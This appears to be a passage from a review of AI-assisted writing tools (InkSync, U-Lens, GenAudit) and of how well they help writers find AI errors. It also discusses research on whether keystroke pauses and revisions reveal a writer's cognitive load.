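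About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they had never worked on. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether the idea had come from them alone or with AI help, and then answered the same question about the wording. Guessing would be right half of the time. The estimated shares of correct answers were:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
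|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | Writer | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Writer | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Writer | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time. Their confidence in these answers averaged 80 out of 100 and was about the same whether they were right or wrong. Participants saw only the sentence during the test, not the original idea, and their own wording may have misled them. But writers rereading a draft also see only the sentences, not the ideas they started from.

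The retyped sentence about Edwin Marsh is such a case, since it states an AI's claim in the writer's words. HaLLMark's automatic colour depends on who typed each word, so it disappears in the cases where people's memory is worst. Writers could mark the claim with HaLLMark's green label instead, but only if they apply it while they still remember where the claim came from.

*Bridging the AI-Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and Buschek, 2026) argues that writers may mistake AI errors for their own work or put too much faith in AI text that they remember as theirs. A writer who believes they found Edwin Marsh on a visit to the archive has little reason to check. The paper proposes showing AI text in a different colour or font, even after the writer accepts it, and keeping a note of its origin through later rewriting. Writers could switch the marks off, since constant colour may distract them.

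The experiment supports the part of this argument about memory. It didn't test whether coloured marks would help people remember which passages the AI wrote, or whether people check a claim less when they think it is their own. The ideas were proposals for solving problems, which participants had no need to verify. The week's delay was also much longer than the gap between drafting and checking for someone who does both in one afternoon.

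### Whether origin helps to find errors

These experiments measured ownership, control, awareness, understanding of the writing process and memory, all of which may matter to writers, teachers and publishers. None of them planted false claims in a draft and counted how many remained with and without marks. That count would matter because a person can know which sentence the AI wrote and still believe a false claim in it.

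The best argument for marking AI passages is that it reduces how much the writer has to check. Suppose a draft has 40 claims, 12 of them from the AI, and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take 200 minutes, while checking only the marked ones would take 60. If the writer took the other 28 from reliable sources, only the marked claims still need checking.

But people also misread sources, rely on memory and introduce errors when they edit. The writer who added the local quarries to the sentence about the station may have confused them with quarries on another line, and that claim would be unmarked. Suppose one claim in 20 is wrong, whoever wrote it. Checking the 12 marked claims would then turn up 0.6 errors on average, and so would checking any other 12. Marking helps the writer find errors only if the AI's claims are wrong more often than the writer's, or if the writer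 has already checked the unmarked claims.

The second condition is probably common among writers who research their own material. The first is harder to judge. Luo and colleagues found that company documents contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims in AI-written investment memos, and some writers working from memory may have a higher error rate. A fair test would compare the error rates of the human and AI passages in the same drafts. InkSync looks for errors more directly, through an audit view that uses the record of AI text.

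The amount of checking that marks could save also shrinks as the AI writes more of the document. A writer who has added a few AI sentences to a researched article only has to check the claims in those sentences, but if the AI wrote the whole document, every claim would be marked and the writer would have to check them all.

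## Editors that lead from a warning to a check

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) describes InkSync, an experimental text editor built around GPT-4, one of the best models at the time. To reduce what a writer has to check, InkSync warns only about edits that add information to the draft, and it offers web searches for checking them.

InkSync's developers first surveyed 64 US knowledge workers, most of whom already used chatbots for editing. 17% of respondents said that when a chatbot returned a new version of a document, they copied all of it. About 60% said they checked new information with an outside tool, such as a search engine, before using it, and InkSync lets writers run that search in the editor.

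### One edit from suggestion to audit

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "The station opened in 1874." The writer asks InkSync's chat panel to add the architect. The model has to reply in a fixed format that the editor can carry out:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Original text | The station opened in 1874. |
| Replacement text | Designed by Edwin Marsh, the station opened in 1874. |
| Source of the edit | Chat |
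| New information | 1 (yes) |

The editor looks for the original sentence in the draft, underlines it and shows the added words in green. Pointing at the underline opens a menu with buttons to accept or dismiss the edit. Because the last field is 1, the menu also shows a warning that the edit contains unverified information and a third button, "Verify".

If the writer clicks "Verify", the model suggests search queries, such as "Edwin Marsh architect railway stations". Each one opens a Google search in a new tab. If the writer finds that the county archive names Albert Finch as the architect, they can label the edit "Incorrect" and dismiss it. The other labels are "Verified" and "Not Sure". No label automatically accepts or dismisses an edit, and a writer can still accept one without checking it.

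Once the writer accepts the edit, the underline and the warning disappear, but the editor keeps a record of which characters came from the AI. The writer or a colleague can later open an audit view, which highlights all the AI text that remains in the document. Passages with new information are yellow and other AI passages are grey. They can run the same kind of search on each passage and label it, which changes the passage's colour.

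### A flag that the model sets itself

The model that writes the edit also decides whether to flag it. It has to detect whether the edit adds information missing from the draft, which is easier than checking whether the edit is true. Laban and colleagues reasoned that a model might be unable to identify the station's designer but still able to detect that the draft had not mentioned Edwin Marsh.

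They tested this on 200 of the more than 12,000 edits that InkSync suggested in their studies, half flagged and half not. They labelled the edits by hand without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with the model on 97.5%. The five disagreements were borderline cases, such as "Your dream vacation gastronomic adventure awaits!"

These were edits to travel emails, where new information is often as plain as a restaurant's name. An edit can also make a text false without adding anything. If the draft says Marsh "probably designed" the station, shortening this to "designed" makes the claim stronger. InkSync instructs the model not to flag rephrased facts that are already in the document, so this edit might get no warning. The editor also treats a missing flag as a "no".

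Writers may miss a warning even when the flag is correct. The chat panel has a button that accepts all its suggested edits at once, so a writer may be able to accept flagged edits without opening the menu that contains the warning.

### How many errors the warnings kept out

The first of two studies measured how often errors got into documents when the editor gave no warnings. Fifty-five people edited sales emails for a fictional travel agency, correcting the language and adding suggestions for a particular customer and destination. They used several versions of the editor, including one with no AI. Laban and colleagues report that 28% of about 200 edited emails contained minor factual errors and 12% contained major ones. One email recommended swimming at Iguazu Falls, where safety rules forbid it.

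Both percentages are rough. The researchers had GPT-4 list possible errors and then reviewed the list by hand, so they could not count any error that GPT-4 missed. But they seem to have divided the number of errors by the number of emails (53 minor and 22 major errors in 192 emails), which overstates the share of affected emails if any email had more than one. Of the 75 errors, 27 were exaggerated sales talk, which a web search would rarely confirm or refute. *Human-Centered NLP* (Laban, 2024) gives similar figures for a larger set of about 300 editing sessions, with minor errors in 28% of emails and major ones in 15%.

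People also made 3 major errors in the 34 emails they wrote with the version that had no AI. They made 18 in the 126 emails they wrote with versions that let them chat with the AI, compared with 4 in 66 with the other versions. This difference could be due to chance.

The second study tested the warnings. Thirty-five people edited emails about trips to Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the researchers expected them to know little about. To make sure that everyone met some errors, the software alternated between normal instructions to the model and instructions to include subtle mistakes. Each person edited one email without warnings, then another with warnings and suggested searches. The averages per person were:

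| Measure | No support | Warnings and searches |
|---|---|---|
| Correct edits suggested | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Wrong edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Checks started | 0 | 2.1 |
| Wrong edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Wrong edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

The share of wrong edits that people kept out of the email nearly doubled, a statistically significant difference, but more than half still got in. People started about one check for every three suggested edits, so they accepted many suggestions without checking them.

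The paper's introduction describes a 44% reduction in the number of wrong edits that people accepted, but its table shows a fall from 2.3 to 1.7, which is about 26%. The 44% is probably instead the share of wrong edits that people kept out when they had support (43.5%).

Even the 26% may not be due entirely to the warnings, because everyone worked without support first and with it second. By the second email, people had practised with the editor and might have noticed that some suggestions were false. The introduction to the new features probably also made them more alert, though tiredness could have made them less so. Giving half the participants the tasks in reverse order would have helped separate these influences from the effect of the warnings.

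The table also has no row for correct edits that people dismissed, so it can't show how much good material they lost.

In the 2024 slides, Laban describes excluding participants who never ran a check, on the grounds that they weren't engaged in the task. This is a sensible way to remove people who click through a study for the money, but it also removes writers who ignore every warning, and a test of warnings should count them. If the same rule applied to the 35 people in the table, the 43.5% describes only those who checked something.

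In a third task, participants had five minutes to audit an email from one of the earlier tasks. When an email was edited with support and then audited, the two stages together prevented or detected 73% of the wrong edits. If editing prevented 43.5%, the audit caught about half of the rest. The auditor had a highlighted list of passages and no writing to do, which may explain why the audit caught so many errors at such a late stage. However, the researchers chose emails with at least five accepted edits, including both right and wrong ones, so that auditors would have something to find. Detected errors also stay in the document until someone corrects them.

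### The time a check takes

A check in InkSync took 44 seconds on average, from clicking "Verify" to choosing a label, and 80% of checks took less than a minute. The editor offered an average of 2.6 search queries per check, and people opened 1.7 of them. At that speed, checking a document with 30 new claims would take

30 × 44 seconds = 1,320 seconds = 22 minutes

Fan and colleagues' annotators worked through claims about research papers at five minutes each. At that rate, the same document would take two and a half hours. If a missed error would waste 60 minutes, a five-minute check that always finds the error is worthwhile when more than one claim in 12 is wrong, while a 44-second check that does the same is worthwhile when more than about one in 82 is wrong.

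Checking a researched article would probably take longer than twenty-two minutes. A search engine can quickly show where a dish comes from, but the architect of a small station may be named only in an archive. The setting also favoured speed. The 35 people started an average of 2.1 checks each while editing, or about 74 in total, so most of the more than 500 checks that Laban and colleagues timed presumably took place during the audit, when people had nothing else to do. A check also ended when the person chose a label, even if the label was "Not Sure" or wrong.

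A fast check can easily produce the wrong verdict. *PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that highlights the evidence for an AI's answer on the web page. The highlighting hardly changed the average time people took to check an answer, from 77 to 75 seconds. It raised their accuracy from 53% to 62%, but they still reached the wrong verdict in 38% of checks.

Writers also spend time checking warnings on correct claims. In the second InkSync study, about half of the suggested edits were wrong, so a check had a good chance of finding an error. If only 2% of claims are wrong, close to the rate in AI-written investment memos, the 30 warnings would cover 0.6 errors on average, and a writer who checked everything would spend about 37 minutes for each error found. That is still less than the 60 minutes an error might take to fix. But most checks would find nothing, and the study was too short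 to show whether writers would keep checking.

### Ranking the doubts and suggesting a next step

InkSync gives every new claim the same warning, so a writer who has time to check only five of 30 claims has to guess which five to check. U-Lens, by Mei and colleagues, ranks the claims and suggests how to check each one.

The software first picks out passages that a reader could question separately. A passage can be a word or phrase, a sentence, a longer section, or a relation between two statements. In the paragraph about the station, the software might pick out the name "Edwin Marsh", the sentence about the fire, and the conflict between the station's opening in 1874 and a mention of passengers in 1870.

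For words, sentences and sections, a statistical model then estimates the probability that outside evidence supports the passage. Its inputs include the passage's length and the uncertainty of its least certain token. Another AI labelled passages from 150 AI-written texts with the help of web searches. Mei and colleagues fitted the statistical model to the passages from 120 of these texts and kept the other 30 texts for testing it. Each passage gets the score

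priority = 1 − estimated probability of support

Relations get a different score, which reflects how confident the software is that the two statements conflict.

A panel beside the text lists the passages, starting with the highest priority. Clicking one opens a card that shows what might be wrong, what evidence would settle the question and what the writer could do next. The card would typically suggest a web search for a name or date, and might suggest a question to put to the model for a vague statement. The writer can also ask a different model, leave the question open or drop the passage. These suggestions came from interviews with 12 people, who tended to search for specific facts but ask the model to explain anything vague.

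Eighteen people tested U-Lens against plain confidence cues. Each reviewed two AI-written texts that they were supposedly about to pass to a teammate, one text with each tool, and half of them used U-Lens first. The plain tool labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support, using the same statistical model. With either tool, people had exactly five checks and could open a relevant Wikipedia page or question a model. The averages were:

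| Measure | Confidence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on passages with no error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Time per check | 3.5 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Correct verdicts on checked passages | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one in correct verdicts. U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check, but whether it helped them reach the right answer is less clear. Even with its explanations, more than a quarter of the verdicts were wrong.

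Combining the two results gives a rough estimate of how many errors people found. With U-Lens, about 4.9 of each person's five checks were of passages with errors. If 72.5% of those verdicts were right, each person identified about 3.5 errors. The same calculation for the plain labels gives about 2.0. This assumes that people judged wrong passages as accurately as correct ones, but the published averages don't show whether they did. Mei and colleagues don't report how many errors remained in the texts people handed over.

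Two features of the data call for caution. Eighteen people with five checks each make 90 verdicts, and 72.5% of 90 is not a whole number. The figures in the first and fourth rows of the table fit 16 people exactly, so two participants may be missing from them. The near-absence of wasted checks is also surprising, because the statistical model's AUROC, a measure of how well scores rank claims, was 0.73 on the 30 test texts, where 0.5 is no better than chance. With a ranking of that quality, people would normally check a fair number of correct passages. People also used their own judgement, and the researchers had chosen the texts they reviewed to avoid those with hardly any errors, so the result may not hold for other texts.

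The ranking may also discourage people from reading the unmarked text. Six participants worried that working from the list broke up their reading or weakened their grasp of the whole. One said that if an error fell in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another spent extra time looking through the unmarked parts when not in a hurry. The study didn't count the errors people missed in unmarked text, so it can't show which reaction was more common.

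### When the tool proposes the correction

After a check, the writer still has to correct the text. GenAudit, by Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024), suggests the correction along with the evidence. It works only on text that should agree with a particular document, such as a summary of a news article.

GenAudit shows the document on the left and the AI's text on the right. For each sentence of the AI's text, a model trained for this task returns the relevant sentences from the document and a revised claim. The editor marks unsupported words in red and any replacement in green, and the writer accepts or rejects each change. If the AI's text named Edwin Marsh as the station's architect but the document, a history of the station, named Albert Finch, GenAudit could suggest Finch's name and link to the sentence where it appears. If the history didn't name an architect, the right suggestion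 would be to delete Marsh's name. If the history named the wrong architect, GenAudit would suggest that wrong name.

Two professional proofreaders and fact-checkers reviewed GenAudit's suggestions for summaries by eight language models, in which about 4% of the words were wrong. GenAudit marked only 40% of those words, but 95% of the words it marked were wrong. The reviewers accepted 78% of its replacements. A writer who accepted every change and did nothing else would therefore leave most of the errors in place and adopt some replacements that the professionals had rejected.

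A more sensitive setting finds more errors but raises more false alarms. In a 1,000-word text with 40 wrong words, the normal setting would mark about 17 words, 16 of them wrong. The setting that finds 60% of the wrong words would mark 60 words, of which only 24 (40%) would be wrong. The tool would therefore catch eight more errors but raise 35 more false alarms.

Krishna and colleagues then tested whether the tool helped people find errors. Twenty-three candidates took a qualifying test, and the best four searched 96 news summaries in which GPT-3.5 had inserted errors. They had three minutes for each summary and saw GenAudit's suggestions for half of the summaries. They found 62.2% of the errors without the suggestions and 79.4% with them.

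This is a clear gain for skilled people under time pressure, but it doesn't show whether they checked the tool's corrections. Someone who accepted every suggestion unread would also find more errors. The paper doesn't report how many wrong corrections people accepted or how many correct words they changed.

The results also don't settle whether people read unmarked text less carefully. In the review by professionals, GenAudit marked 55% of the wrong words in summaries of news articles. If it also marked 55% of the planted errors, and people accepted all of those marks, they found about 54% of the errors it missed, somewhat fewer than the 62% they found working alone. If it marked only 40% of the planted errors, they found about 66% of the rest.

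TreeWriter, another editor, highlights the AI's changes and asks the writer to confirm them before they take effect. According to *TreeWriter* (2026), many participants said they still often accepted suggestions without inspecting them closely. GenAudit's corrections come with evidence, which makes them easier to check than ordinary suggestions, but the evidence may also make a wrong correction more convincing.

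### Why a next step may help where a score does not

A confidence score doesn't change c, the time a check takes. InkSync's search queries, U-Lens's cards and GenAudit's links all reduce that time, and they help just after the writer learns that the text may be wrong.

These editors may also help by turning the doubt into a specific question. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, confidence scores didn't raise accuracy even with a search panel beside every answer. A label such as "low support" on the sentence about Edwin Marsh could refer to the name, the year or the word "designed". One participant in the U-Lens study objected to such labels for this reason, asking "what exactly are you questioning?" If a card instead states that the model may have confused two architects, the writer knows what to search for.

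The U-Lens results offer some support for this explanation. Once people had chosen how to check a passage, they took an average of 159 seconds to reach a verdict with U-Lens and 211 seconds with the plain labels. Ten of the 18 participants said U-Lens helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a page. But participants followed the card's main recommendation in only 43 of 90 checks, so the recommended tool probably mattered less than the card's description of the problem.

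The reduction in wasted checks has a simpler explanation, since U-Lens pointed to smaller passages and ranked them. A tool that did this without giving advice might have reduced wasted checks as much. InkSync combined its warning with search queries, and GenAudit combined its corrections with evidence, so those studies can't separate the effects of each part either. An experiment could do so by giving all participants the same ranked list of doubtful passages and suggesting a next step to only half the participants.

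### Edits that nobody reviews one by one

InkSync relies on the writer to review each edit before it enters the draft. But many people now give a model a whole document with a list of changes and get back a finished version. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) simulated long editing jobs of this kind in 52 professional fields, including programming and music notation. After 20 interactions, leading models of early 2026, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of the documents' content. The errors were sparse but severe, and the models did not flag them.

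A flag for new information may miss this kind of damage, because a model that alters a passage by accident is unlikely to flag the change. An editor can find the altered words without relying on the model by comparing the versions before and after the edit, as InkSync does when it displays a suggestion. That comparison shows accidental changes alongside the ones the writer asked for, and after 20 rounds of editing there could be hundreds of both.

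## What pauses and revisions say about cognitive load

A text editor can time every key press, but it has to infer cognitive load from those times. Prompts based on typing will reach overloaded writers only if typing changes recognisably when a task gets harder.

### From key presses to pauses and bursts

A keystroke logger adds a row to a file each time the writer presses a key or uses the mouse. The logger used for *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (Crossley, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) records, in milliseconds (ms), when each key went down and came up, along with the cursor's position and the change to the text. The gap between two keystrokes is usually measured from one key press to the next, as *Cognitive Writing Process Characteristics in Alzheimer’s Disease* describes for Inputlog, a logging program that writing researchers often use.

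A pause is a gap in typing longer than a set threshold. One common threshold is 200 ms, which leaves out most gaps that only reflect the time fingers need to move. Another is 2 seconds, because longer gaps tend to accompany planning and revising. Crossley and colleagues used both, as did *Envisioning multilingualism in source-based writing in L1, L2, and L3* for its 280 logs. A burst is a stretch of typing between two pauses or revisions.

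Suppose a writer types "opened in 1847", notices the slip and changes the year to 1874. The log might look like this, with 150 ms between the other keys in each row:

| Keys | Gap before the first key |
|---|---|
| "opened" and a space | Start of the log |
| "in" and a space | 600 ms |
| "1847" | 2,500 ms |
| Backspace, twice | 1,200 ms |
| "74" | 3,200 ms |

The log covers 9.45 seconds and 18 keystrokes. The finished text has 14 characters, so the writer used 18 ÷ 14 = 1.29 keystrokes per character. The two backspaces count as one revision because no pause separates them, and one revision in 9.45 seconds is a rate of 6.3 per minute. The number of pauses and bursts depends on the threshold:

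| Threshold | Pauses | Total time in pauses | Bursts | Average burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 4 | 7.5 seconds | 4 | 4.0 characters |
| 1 second | 3 | 6.9 seconds | 3 | 5.3 characters |
| 2 seconds | 2 | 5.7 seconds | 3 | 5.3 characters |
| 3 seconds | 1 | 3.2 seconds | 2 | 8.0 characters |

If any gap between keystrokes longer than 200 ms counts as a pause, the writer seems to spend 79% of the time pausing, but with a 3-second threshold the same log looks like fluent typing with one interruption.

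The threshold also matters in real logs. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) compared the length of AI insertions with the length of writers' own bursts in 1,253 sessions. The AI insertions were longer at every threshold, but the standardised difference (the average difference divided by its standard deviation) fell from 3.73 at a threshold of 0.5 seconds to 0.52 at 3 seconds.

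No pause length cleanly separates thinking from typing. Dinc, Kieser and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Heavy-Tailed Keystroke Dynamics with Eye Tracking Reveals Temporal Flexibility*, collected 131,718 gaps between keystrokes from 55 students writing answers to physics problems. They could describe the gaps as three groups, with medians of 0.16, 0.48 and 1.69 seconds, but the groups overlapped.

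Li and An (2026), in *A Bayesian hierarchical mixture model for extracting process features*, sorted 309 students' pauses by whether they fell within or between words, then fitted a statistical model to them instead of using one cut-off. Short essays contain few pauses, so the model pulls each student's estimates towards the group average. A text editor that had logged only one paragraph would also have few pauses to work with.

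Other software uses simple rules to label what the writer is doing. *IRIS* (2026), a tool for exploring a document's history, labels a long pause before a burst as planning, rapid typing as turning ideas into sentences, and a segment with more than three deletions as reviewing. The change from 1847 to 1874 corrected a factual error but took only two deletions, so this rule would not label it as reviewing.

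### Whether harder questions change how people type

Oliveira, Conijn and colleagues (2020) tested how pauses and revisions relate to cognitive load in *Writing analytics across essay tasks with different cognitive load demands*, a paper for the educational technology conference ASCILITE. Forty-six University of Melbourne students answered six questions about university life. The questions followed Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning goals from remembering to creating. The first asked why the student had chosen the university, the fourth asked how preparing for an assignment compares with preparing for an exam, and the fifth asked whether the university should support a struggling student. Twenty-nine students worked from the easiest question to the hardest, and the other 17 in the opposite order.

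The researchers compared each question with the next, which gave five steps up in expected load. They set the pause threshold at two standard deviations above the average gap in a separate copying task.

| Measure | Average (standard deviation) | From question 4 to 5 | Other four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between words | 443 ms (177) | Longer | Longer on one step |
| Burst length | 4.69 words (4.01) | Shorter | No clear change |
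| Revisions per minute | 5.56 (4.23) | Fewer | No clear change |
| Keystrokes per final character | 1.59 (1.00) | More | No clear change |
| Words per minute | 21.0 (14.1) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Pauses within words, per keystroke | 0.013 (0.014) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Pauses between words, per keystroke | 0.018 (0.012) | No clear change | No clear change |

The effects on burst length and revisions were the largest, although Oliveira and colleagues graph the effect sizes (Cohen's d) without stating the numbers. Only five of the 35 comparisons showed a clear change, and four of those were between questions 4 and 5. The paper is also inconsistent about when the other increase in the gap between words occurred, giving it as between questions 1 and 2 in the results but between questions 2 and 3 in the discussion.

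In the Melbourne study, students revised less often on the question that was supposed to be harder. This contradicts the common assumption that frequent revisions signal difficulty. Crossley and colleagues, for example, suggest that software could treat them as a sign that a writer is struggling with ideas or spelling. One plausible reason for the drop is that revising requires working memory, so an overloaded writer may leave a clumsy sentence alone and never see a prompt that appears only after frequent revisions.

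However, the time allowed and the materials changed between questions 4 and 5, as well as the difficulty. Students had 20 minutes for the first four questions (five minutes each) and 30 minutes for the last two (15 minutes each), for which they also had two printed texts to consult. Time spent reading lowers the number of revisions per minute even if the student writes in the same way. For example, 40 revisions in eight minutes is 5.0 per minute, but adding four minutes of reading lowers this to 3.3. Reading should also have lowered the number of words per minute, which showed no clear change, so reading may not be the whole explanation.

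There is some evidence that people pause longer before more difficult words. In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) correlated the complexity of each piece of text with the length of the gap before it. The correlation was typically between 0.35 and 0.55 when people composed text, and below 0.15 when they copied it. Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company with a commercial interest in the subject. Even a correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained, so a long gap before one difficult word is weak evidence about the writer's state.

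### Measuring load without the keyboard

Oliveira and colleagues assumed that their questions differed in cognitive load, but didn't measure it. To find out whether typing reflects load, researchers need to measure load separately in the same people.

The simplest way to measure cognitive load is to ask writers to rate it. Some studies use a single question about mental effort, answered on a nine-point scale. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration after a task. These ratings are quick to collect, but a rating given after an essay can't show which sentence was difficult, and people may misremember the effort.

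A secondary task measures cognitive load while the person works. For example, a participant might write an essay and press a button whenever a tone sounds. If they normally react in 300 ms but take 500 ms while writing, the extra 200 ms suggests that writing left them with less attention for the tone. This measure doesn't depend on memory or self-knowledge. But the tones interrupt the writing and add pauses, so the method suits a laboratory better than everyday writing software.

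Yao and Fan (2025) designed a questionnaire specifically for people who write in a second language with AI. Their *Cognitive load scale for AI-assisted L2 writing* has 18 questions about mental effort, each answered from 1 to 7. They developed it with 241 students in China and tested it with another 305. Each student had 40 minutes to write a 250-word essay with help from the chatbot DeepSeek. The averages in the second group were:

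| Part of the work | Example | Average effort |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating AI output | Judging whether information is accurate | 4.81 |
| Managing prompts | Rephrasing a request that didn't help | 4.55 |
| Combining AI text with one's own | Rewriting AI sentences | 4.40 |
| Core writing | Choosing an argument, finding words | 3.48 |

Students reported putting the most effort into evaluating the AI's output. Yao and Fan interpret the low effort score for core writing as a sign that AI took over some of that work. That is plausible, but every student used AI, so the study can't show how much effort core writing would have taken without it. The high effort score for evaluation also doesn't show that students found errors.

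Total scores correlated at 0.72 with the nine-point effort rating. This suggests that the two questionnaires measure something similar, although the same people completed both right after the essay. Neither study compared typing with measured load, because Oliveira and colleagues logged keystrokes without measuring load, and Yao and Fan did the reverse.

### What a pause can mean

A writer may stop typing for 20 seconds to plan a sentence, read the last paragraph, look up a date or answer the door.

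Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026), in *AToM CoWriter*, asked people what they were doing when they got stuck. Sixteen engineers spent 40 minutes writing a short story and made 152 reports. For each report, they chose one of six activities:

| Reported activity | Median pause before the report | Characters deleted in the last two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | 76 seconds | 17 |
| Organising ideas | 30 seconds | 41 |
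| Generating ideas | 27 seconds | 41 |
| Revising | 19 seconds | 35 |
| Putting ideas into words | 16 seconds | 47 |
| Evaluating the text | 12 seconds | 66 |

The longest pauses came before reports about goals, which most writers set near the start. Deletions were a poor sign of revising, since people who said they were revising had deleted less than those who were generating ideas. The editor played a reminder sound after ten seconds without activity, which probably affected the shorter pauses. Because people reported only when they were stuck, the figures don't show how long they paused when writing was going well.

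Eye tracking gives a more direct picture. Dinc and colleagues recorded where their students looked during each gap in typing:

| Length of gap | Time looking at the answer | Time looking at the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.36 seconds | 84% | 3% |
| 0.36 to 1.47 seconds | 81% | 6% |
| 1.47 to 16.9 seconds | 53% | 28% |
| Over 16.9 seconds | 23% | 51% |

During the longest pauses, students spent about half the time looking at the diagram that came with the problem. A writer might similarly pause to read the county archive and find out who designed the station, so a long pause could be a sign that the writer is already checking. Students with relatively few long pauses did better on one of the six problems, but there was no reliable link on the other five.

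In some loggers' records, a pause to read a source looks the same as a break. The logger that Crossley and colleagues used records only what happens in the text boxes on its own web page, so a writer who opens an archive page in another tab and one who makes tea both leave an empty stretch in the log. Inputlog can also record activity in other windows, which would distinguish these two writers but requires more surveillance. Even then, the log would show only that the archive page was open, not whether the writer was reading it.

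People also differ in their normal typing speed. Condrey cites an average of 52 words per minute among 168,000 people, with a standard deviation of about 25. At five characters a word, someone typing 77 words per minute averages 156 ms per character, while someone typing 27 averages 444 ms. A 200 ms threshold would identify occasional pauses in the first person's typing but count many of the second person's ordinary gaps as pauses. Age, motor impairments, stress and writing in a second language can also slow typing.

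A text editor could measure how someone normally types and set a personal threshold for pauses, such as two standard deviations above their average gap between keystrokes. A fast typist with an average gap of 150 ms and a standard deviation of 50 ms would have a threshold of 250 ms. A slow typist with an average of 400 ms and a standard deviation of 150 ms would have a threshold of 700 ms. A 600 ms gap would then count as a pause only for the fast typist. This corrects for typing speed, but it doesn't show why the person stopped. The threshold may also be wrong on a day when the writer is tired or using a different keyboard.

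### Why copied text looks like easy writing

Copying removes most of the work of composition but still requires typing. Crossley and colleagues compared 500 argumentative essays that online workers had composed with copies that other workers typed out. The composed essays dated from before the release of ChatGPT and averaged 365 words. The averages per essay were:

| Measure | Composing | Copying |
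|---|---|---|
| Length of pauses over 200 ms | 1.65 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Total time in pauses over 2 seconds | 1,009 seconds | 508 seconds |
| Number of pauses over 2 seconds | 79 | 67 |
| Pauses over 200 ms within words | 409 | 765 |
| Revisions | 126 | 52 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Insertions into earlier text | 33 | 4 |
| Typical typing time between revisions | 6.3 seconds | 12.2 seconds |

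People who copied an essay typed for about twice as long between revisions as people who composed one, and deleted far fewer words. A program that used 65 such measures correctly classified 297 of 300 essays as composed or copied. But not every measure distinguished the two well. Copying produced nearly as many pauses over two seconds as composing, and more short pauses within words, perhaps because people looked back at the original. The copyists were also told to reproduce the text exactly, so they had little reason to revise anything but typing mistakes.

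Someone who retypes an AI draft without checking it would probably leave a similar log, with long bursts and few revisions. Software that treated revisions as a sign of difficulty would classify the writing as easy and the writer as needing no help. The Melbourne results make the revision rate even harder to interpret, because a low rate could come from copying or from struggling with a hard question. Burst length might help separate the two, since bursts were longer in copying and shorter on the harder question. If the writer pastes the draft, the log shows a single large insertion and there are no bursts to measure.

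### How AI help changes the log

Writers who use AI more selectively type less, because they spend part of their time reading and judging suggestions. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about the effects of social media. Some wrote alone, and the others used a tool based on GPT-3 that suggested text when they stopped typing for about two seconds.

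People with the tool took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds compared with 269. Suggestions were on the screen for 109 to 112 seconds, when people were not typing, because suggestions disappeared once typing resumed. The researchers calculated that the tool would have shown suggestions for 72 seconds to people who wrote without it. They attribute the remaining 37 to 42 seconds, about a sixth of the session, to evaluating suggestions.

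Nineteen people also watched replays of their own sessions and described what they had been thinking. One recalled, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Many judged a suggestion by whether they agreed with it, which makes sense for an opinion but is a poor way to check a fact such as an architect's name. Two came to trust the tool enough to accept suggestions without reading them in full. Another typed quickly to stop suggestions from appearing, so this person's fluent typing was a sign of annoyance with the tool.

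In another collection of essays and stories, Davalos and Zhang found that writers paused for two seconds or more 3.3 times per 100 logged events in sessions where they accepted at least three AI suggestions, compared with 1.5 times in sessions where they accepted fewer. The writers chose how much AI text to accept, so the tool may not have caused the whole difference. Immediately after accepting a suggestion, writers typically paused for 2.8 seconds, about 19 times their usual gap between keys. They may have been reading the new text, planning the next sentence or waiting for another suggestion. A text editor calibrated on someone's unaided writing could misclassify these routine pauses as overload.

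The broadest evidence comes from *Metacognitive Filtering and Cognitive Offloading in AI-Assisted L2 Writing* (Alghamdi and Alghizzi, 2026), a review of 33 studies that used keystroke logs, eye tracking, screen recordings or similar methods to observe second-language writers responding to AI feedback. For small corrections, such as grammar and spelling, writers usually began revising within five seconds. For feedback on argument or organisation, the average delay was between 7 and 21 seconds, and writers returned to the same passage in about 63% of these revisions.

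Six of the studies described people who accepted more than 90% of suggestions, took under a second to do so and rarely reread the result. More broadly, 17 studies found signs that writers were handing decisions to the AI, for instance by accepting suggestions without inspecting them. A tool that treated long pauses as a sign of overload would tend to interrupt writers who were considering the suggestions and miss those who accepted them almost instantly.

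Suppose two writers receive the AI paragraph that names the wrong architect. One spends five minutes in the archive, then replaces "Edwin Marsh" with "Albert Finch". The log shows a gap of about 300 seconds, 11 deleted characters and 12 new ones. The other writer accepts the paragraph and keeps typing. Their pauses would suggest that the first writer is having more trouble.

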